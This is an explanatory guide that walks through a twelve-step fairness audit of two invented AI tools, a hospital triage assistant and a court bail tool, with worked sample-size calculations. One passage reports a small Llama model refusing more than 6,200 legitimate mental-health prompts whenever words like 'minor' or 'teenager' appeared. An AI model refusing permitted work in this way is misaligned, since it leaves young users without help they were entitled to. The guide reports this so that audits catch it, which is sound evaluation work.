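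HALF, a set of fairness scores from Mekky and colleagues, also weights results by the severity of harm. Its five stages are finding suitable datasets, adapting them where necessary, defining the task and the measure, running the models, and combining the scores. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health count three times as much as chatbots and news summaries, with education, translation and recommendations in between. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that these weights are value judgments.

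They also report that weighting changes the results considerably, lowering Claude 4's score from 76 to 61. This appears to be a mistake, because the plain average of Claude 4's twelve published scores is already about 61. For all eight models, the "unweighted" figure matches the score on a single dataset, a test of stereotypes in chatbots. When the averages are recalculated, weighting changes no model's score by more than about three points. Severity still matters, but an auditor of one tool needs to compare the errors that tool can make, and a weight for news summaries does not help with that.

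### Two invented systems

The procedure below has twelve steps. An independent auditor applies it to two invented systems, one in a hospital and one in a court.

| | Triage assistant | Bail tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads** | The nurse's notes and the patient's own description | The police report, criminal record and lawyers' submissions |
| **Produces** | An urgency level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent) | A draft recommendation of release or cash bail, with reasons |
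| **Who decides** | A triage nurse | A judge |
| **Main harm to the person** | A real emergency gets level 3, 4 or 5 | Someone who would have returned to court and committed no crime has to pay bail |
| **Harm to others** | A minor complaint gets level 1 or 2 and delays other patients | A released defendant commits a new crime |

### 1. Define the decision and the harm

The auditor first turns each output into something countable. For the triage assistant, this is whether a patient with a real emergency gets level 1 or 2. For the bail tool, it is whether the draft recommends release. The direction of the error also matters, so *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), a study of children's emergency cases, separates under-triage from over-triage.

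The auditor then asks the hospital's clinicians how large a gap would matter. Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 emergencies a year from one group. If the assistant recognises 87% of them instead of 90%, it misses 30 more emergencies. The clinicians decide that a gap of this size is unacceptable, so they set the equivalence margin at three percentage points. The court chooses the same margin for the bail tool.

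### 2. Agree which differences are warranted

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) defines bias as systematic differences between groups that clinically or operationally relevant factors do not justify. Someone has to decide which factors justify a difference. Before running their tests, Bellibatlu and colleagues fixed a list stating which direction of difference is clinically defensible for each attribute and decision.

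For the triage assistant, the auditor brings together clinicians and patients. They agree that old age can make a fall more urgent and that pregnancy can make abdominal pain more urgent, but that race should not affect the urgency of either. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), which introduced EquityMedQA, stresses the value of raters with varied backgrounds and expertise.

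The bail panel, made up of prosecutors, defence lawyers and people who have been through the bail system, is likely to disagree more. The law may let a judge consider whether a defendant has a fixed address, because it could affect whether the defendant returns to court. A homeless defendant's lawyer may reply that this punishes people for being poor. If the panel cannot agree, the auditor records both positions and reports the results under each.

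Clinicians also mark the range of acceptable answers for each triage case. Level 2 and level 3 may both be reasonable for the same patient, but a tool that consistently gives white patients level 2 and Black patients level 3 is still biased. The auditor reports changes within the acceptable range separately from those that move an answer outside it, which are worse. Getting enough expert time is hard. At the time of their paper, Bellibatlu and colleagues had found one clinician to review four draft ranges, two of which were outside her specialty.

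### 3. Fix the configuration

The auditor records the tool's full configuration, including any documents it can search. The vendor agrees not to change the configuration during the test, but the auditor still has to check that it stays the same. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent 400 requests to one model through a commercial service, the service returned 48 system fingerprints, which are codes that identify the set-up behind an answer. The auditor saves this code with every answer if the service provides one.

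Before seeing any results, the auditor also files a dated plan with an outside registry. The plan lists the comparisons, the margin and the statistical tests, so that others can tell if anyone later drops an unwelcome comparison.

### 4. Build cases from local records

Only about one in 20 evaluations of language models in healthcare used real patient data, according to a review in *JAMA* covered by Inside Precision Medicine. To avoid the weaknesses of invented cases, the auditor draws separate random samples of the past year's emergency visits and bail cases. The auditor adds extra close calls, which are the cases most likely to reveal a bias, then gives each close call less weight in the final average to restore the real mix. Staff remove anything that identifies a person or contradicts the changed detail, such as a "Mrs" in a record that now describes a man. They leave out cases where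 the change would make no sense, such as describing a pregnant patient as male.

The vendor does not see the cases beforehand, so it cannot tune the tool to them. The hospital runs the test on its own computers where possible.

### 5. Choose several cues

In use, the triage assistant will receive cues that include the patient's name, recorded race and sex, and a note that the patient is speaking through an interpreter. The bail tool's cues include the defendant's name and neighbourhood, and the defendant's dialect in a recorded statement.

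Every version of a case should have the same fields and about the same number of words. In an early design, Bellibatlu and colleagues could not separate the effect of a patient's limited English from the effect of a differently worded description. They solved this by stating every attribute in every version and matching the word counts. They also added control versions with an irrelevant attribute or a rare word, to measure how much the model's output changes with any change in the text.

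Each extra cue adds another comparison, and more comparisons require more cases. In this example, the auditor settles on ten for each system.

### 6. Measure the noise

The auditor runs a pilot with 100 cases per system, repeating each version ten times. The software sends the versions in random order so that a change in the service during the pilot affects all groups about equally, and it records the time of each request. The auditor calculates a separate noise floor for each decision and each version.

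A pilot with only a few cases can give a badly wrong estimate of the noise floor, the rate of flips from noise alone. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured 13.6% with four cases and 8.7% with sixteen. They wanted enough cases to expect 25 such flips, so the second estimate raised the number of cases they needed from 184 to 289.

### How many cases are needed

Suppose the triage assistant recognises 90% of emergencies when the record describes a patient from one group. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 87% for another group. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. The number of paired cases is

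*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

Here *z*₁ is 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and *z*₂ is 0.84, which gives 80% power. The effect *δ* is 0.03. The paired difference is 1 if the tool recognises the emergency only in the first version, −1 if only in the second, and 0 if the answers match, and *σ*² is its variance. With one independent draw for each version, and every case equally difficult, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.87 × 0.13, or 0.203. So

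*n* = 7.85 × 0.203 / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula of this kind for comparing two models. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests for language models, uses the formula in reverse to calculate the smallest difference that each test could reliably detect.

If ten comparisons share the 5% allowance for false alarms equally, each gets 0.5%. This raises *z*₁ to 2.81 and the number of cases to about 3,000. Larger effects need far fewer cases because the required number falls with the square of the effect. For a single comparison, about 200 cases would be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. According to the power analysis in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tests with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs and an even stricter correction could reliably detect only differences of about four to five points or more.

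The calculation assumes that the tool has the same 90% chance of recognising every emergency, but real cases vary. Suppose that four-fifths of emergencies are obvious and the tool always recognises them, while the other fifth are close calls, for which its success rate falls from 50% to 35%. The averages are still 90% and 87%, but the two answers now differ in 10% of pairs instead of about 20%. This halves the variance, and therefore the number of cases needed.

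| | One comparison | Ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| **All cases alike** | 1,770 | 3,000 |
| **Four-fifths obvious, one run per version** | 860 | 1,470 |
| **Four-fifths obvious, five runs per version** | 200 | 340 |

The auditor can estimate *σ*² without guessing the mix, because it equals the expected flip rate minus *δ*², and the pilot provides an estimate of the flip rate. Sample sizes calculated from observed disagreement can differ greatly from those given by the usual formula for independent answers, by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7 in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that the variance shrinks when the paired answers are correlated. They will be correlated if, for example, an emergency is obvious in both versions.

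Repeated runs are useful when expert time is scarce, because the audit then needs fewer cases. At ten minutes of a clinician's time per case, reducing the number of cases from 1,470 to 340 cuts the total from 245 hours to 57. With ten altered versions and one reference version of each case, the repeated runs raise the number of requests to the model only from about 16,000 to 19,000.

An auditor who uses an ordinary sample-size calculator can end up testing too few pairs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example that needs 1,028 pairs, and shows that users of several popular calculators would get about half that number if they applied a common but mistaken correction for pairing.

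Showing that a bias is negligible requires a separate sample-size calculation. If all cases are alike and the true gap is zero, about 1,700 pairs give an 80% chance of ruling out a three-point gap in a single comparison. If the true gap is one point, the auditor needs about 2,900 pairs for the same 80% chance.

In this example, about 20% of pairs disagree in both pilots, so the auditor prepares 3,000 cases for each system.

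### 7. Run the paired tests

The auditor sends each version as a separate request, tests the direction of the changes, and plants a disparity of known size to check that the analysis can find it.

Refusals and blank answers also count as results. In the HALF tests, one small Llama model refused more than 6,200 prompts about stress and mental health, blocking legitimate requests when words such as "minor" or "teenager" appeared. An auditor who discarded the refusals would have missed that the model served young people worse.

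With 3,000 cases and a correction for ten comparisons, each measured gap is uncertain by about 2.3 points either way. Three of the invented results are:

| Comparison | Gap in percentage points | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Triage:** emergencies missed more often when the patient uses an interpreter | 4.0 | 1.7 to 6.3 |
| **Triage:** emergencies missed more often when the record says "Black" rather than "white" | 0.5 | −1.8 to 2.8 |
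| **Bail:** release recommended less often when the statement is in African American English | 1.8 | −0.5 to 4.1 |

### 8. Compare error rates on real outcomes

Next, the hospital runs the triage assistant in the background for several months without showing its answers to staff. The auditor identifies emergencies from later events such as intensive care, urgent surgery or death, then compares how often the assistant missed them in each group. Some patients the hospital sent home will have gone to other hospitals, so the auditor needs those hospitals' records too.

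This step needs more patients than the paired test because each patient belongs to only one group. To detect a rise in missed emergencies from 10% to 13%, the auditor needs about 1,770 emergencies in each group. If one visit in ten is an emergency, that means about 17,700 visits per group, and a single hospital could take years to record that many for a small minority. Hospitals that use the same configuration could pool their results.

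The auditor can calculate only a range for the bail tool's error rates, because the outcomes of detained defendants are unknown. The court can also randomise which cases come with a draft, but should do so only after the tool has done well in the earlier tests, since the drafts could affect real defendants.

### 9. Test the whole system with its users

A tool's own accuracy does not reliably predict how good people's decisions will be when they use it. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) cites one study in which clinicians were no more accurate with a language model than without one, and another in which people and AI together outperformed either alone.

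The auditor asks triage nurses to assess actors playing patients, some with the assistant and some without. Some of the actors speak through an interpreter. Judges read mock bail files with or without a draft from the tool. Each judge sees only one version of a file, since a judge who saw both would recognise the test. The auditor compares the final decisions and counts how often the nurses and judges overrule the tool for each group. If nurses correct most of the emergencies the assistant misses, but do so less often for patients with interpreters, the complete system is more biased than one would expect from the nurses' overall correction rate.

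Patients and defendants can also report what happened to them, though satisfaction ratings alone are not enough. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 26 students submitted their ChatGPT conversations with a note on what they wanted and whether they got it. Their average rating was 4.19 out of 5, even though 23.1% of their tasks failed. The sample was small and the students chose which conversations to submit, but a hospital could use a similar form to ask whether patients managed to explain their symptoms.

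### 10. Trace the causes

The auditor starts with what the hospital or court controls. The triage assistant misses more emergencies among patients with interpreters, so the auditor first removes each line of the hospital's prompt in turn, then changes the wording of the note about the interpreter. If neither closes the gap, the auditor next examines the vendor's fine-tuning examples. If the vendor refuses to provide them, the auditor reports the gap, the causes already ruled out and the refusal, and the hospital can still act on the gap without knowing its cause.

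### 11. Report

The vendor, hospital and court get a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to point out factual errors. They cannot delay publication or remove a result. The auditor publishes their replies along with the findings.

### 12. Repeat after each update

The auditor must repeat the full audit after a new model version or a major change to the prompt or the documents the tool can search. For smaller changes, the auditor can run a quick check with 200 cases, which would probably catch a ten-point fall but miss a three-point one. Commercial services sometimes change a model without notice, so the hospital also runs the quick check every week.

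A weekly check with a 5% false alarm rate will produce two or three false alarms a year. An alarm should therefore trigger a larger test before anyone concludes that the tool has become biased. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that hospitals serving poorer patients are often the least able to afford repeated testing. A vendor or regulator could pay for the weekly checks.

### What the report must contain

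Another auditor should be able to repeat the work from the report. It needs to include:

- who chose and paid the auditor, and any ties to the vendor, hospital or court
- the exact configuration and the dates of the tests
- the source of the cases, how the auditor selected and edited them, and who reviewed them
- the warranted differences, the margin and any disagreements about them
- the noise floor for each decision and version
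- every planned comparison, with its size, direction and uncertainty, including those that found nothing
- error rates for each group, with the number of people and the outcomes that nobody could observe
- the decisions people made with and without the tool
- the likely causes, and any access that the vendor refused
- the groups, languages and uses that the auditor did not test

The auditor publishes the analysis code and any cases that contain no private information. Real records stay with the hospital or court, where a second auditor can examine them under a confidentiality agreement.

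### What counts as failing

The auditor fixes the rule for a verdict in advance. A reasonable rule for the paired tests is:

| Interval for the gap | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely within three points of zero | Any bias is negligible |
| Excludes zero and extends beyond three points | Fail |
| Includes zero and extends beyond three points | Inconclusive |

The triage assistant fails the audit for patients with interpreters, because the gap is real and could be as large as 6.3 points. Any effect of recorded race is negligible. The bail tool's result for dialect is inconclusive, so the court needs more cases before it can rely on the tool for defendants who speak African American English.

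This rule is stricter than requiring proof that a gap exceeds three points. The looser rule would let the triage assistant stay in use, since its true gap could be as small as 1.7 points. In an emergency department, the vendor should have to show that a known bias is too small to matter.

The auditor applies the same rule to gaps in error rates and in the final decisions of nurses and judges. A tool should also fail if it is dangerously inaccurate for everyone, even if its error rates are equal across groups. A failure for one group should still count when the average across groups is good.

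### Who can act on it

An independent auditor usually has no power to stop anyone from using a tool. Runquist argues that the leaders who buy, deploy and monitor AI in American health systems have the most direct influence over whether it widens disparities. In this example, the hospital's leaders could suspend the triage assistant for patients with interpreters and have a nurse assess them without it. They would then have to check that these patients did not wait longer. The vendor could correct its fine-tuning examples, and the hospital could withhold further payment until the assistant passes a retest.

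Public authorities can help a city's hospitals act together, which gives them much more influence over a large vendor than one hospital is likely to have alone. New York City's health department, for example, set up the Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms and worked with local health systems to revise biased algorithms, according to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026).

The court's administrators could withdraw the bail tool or restrict its use, and judges could decide without reading its draft. Defence lawyers could cite the published results when they challenge a decision, provided the court discloses that the judge had a draft from the tool.
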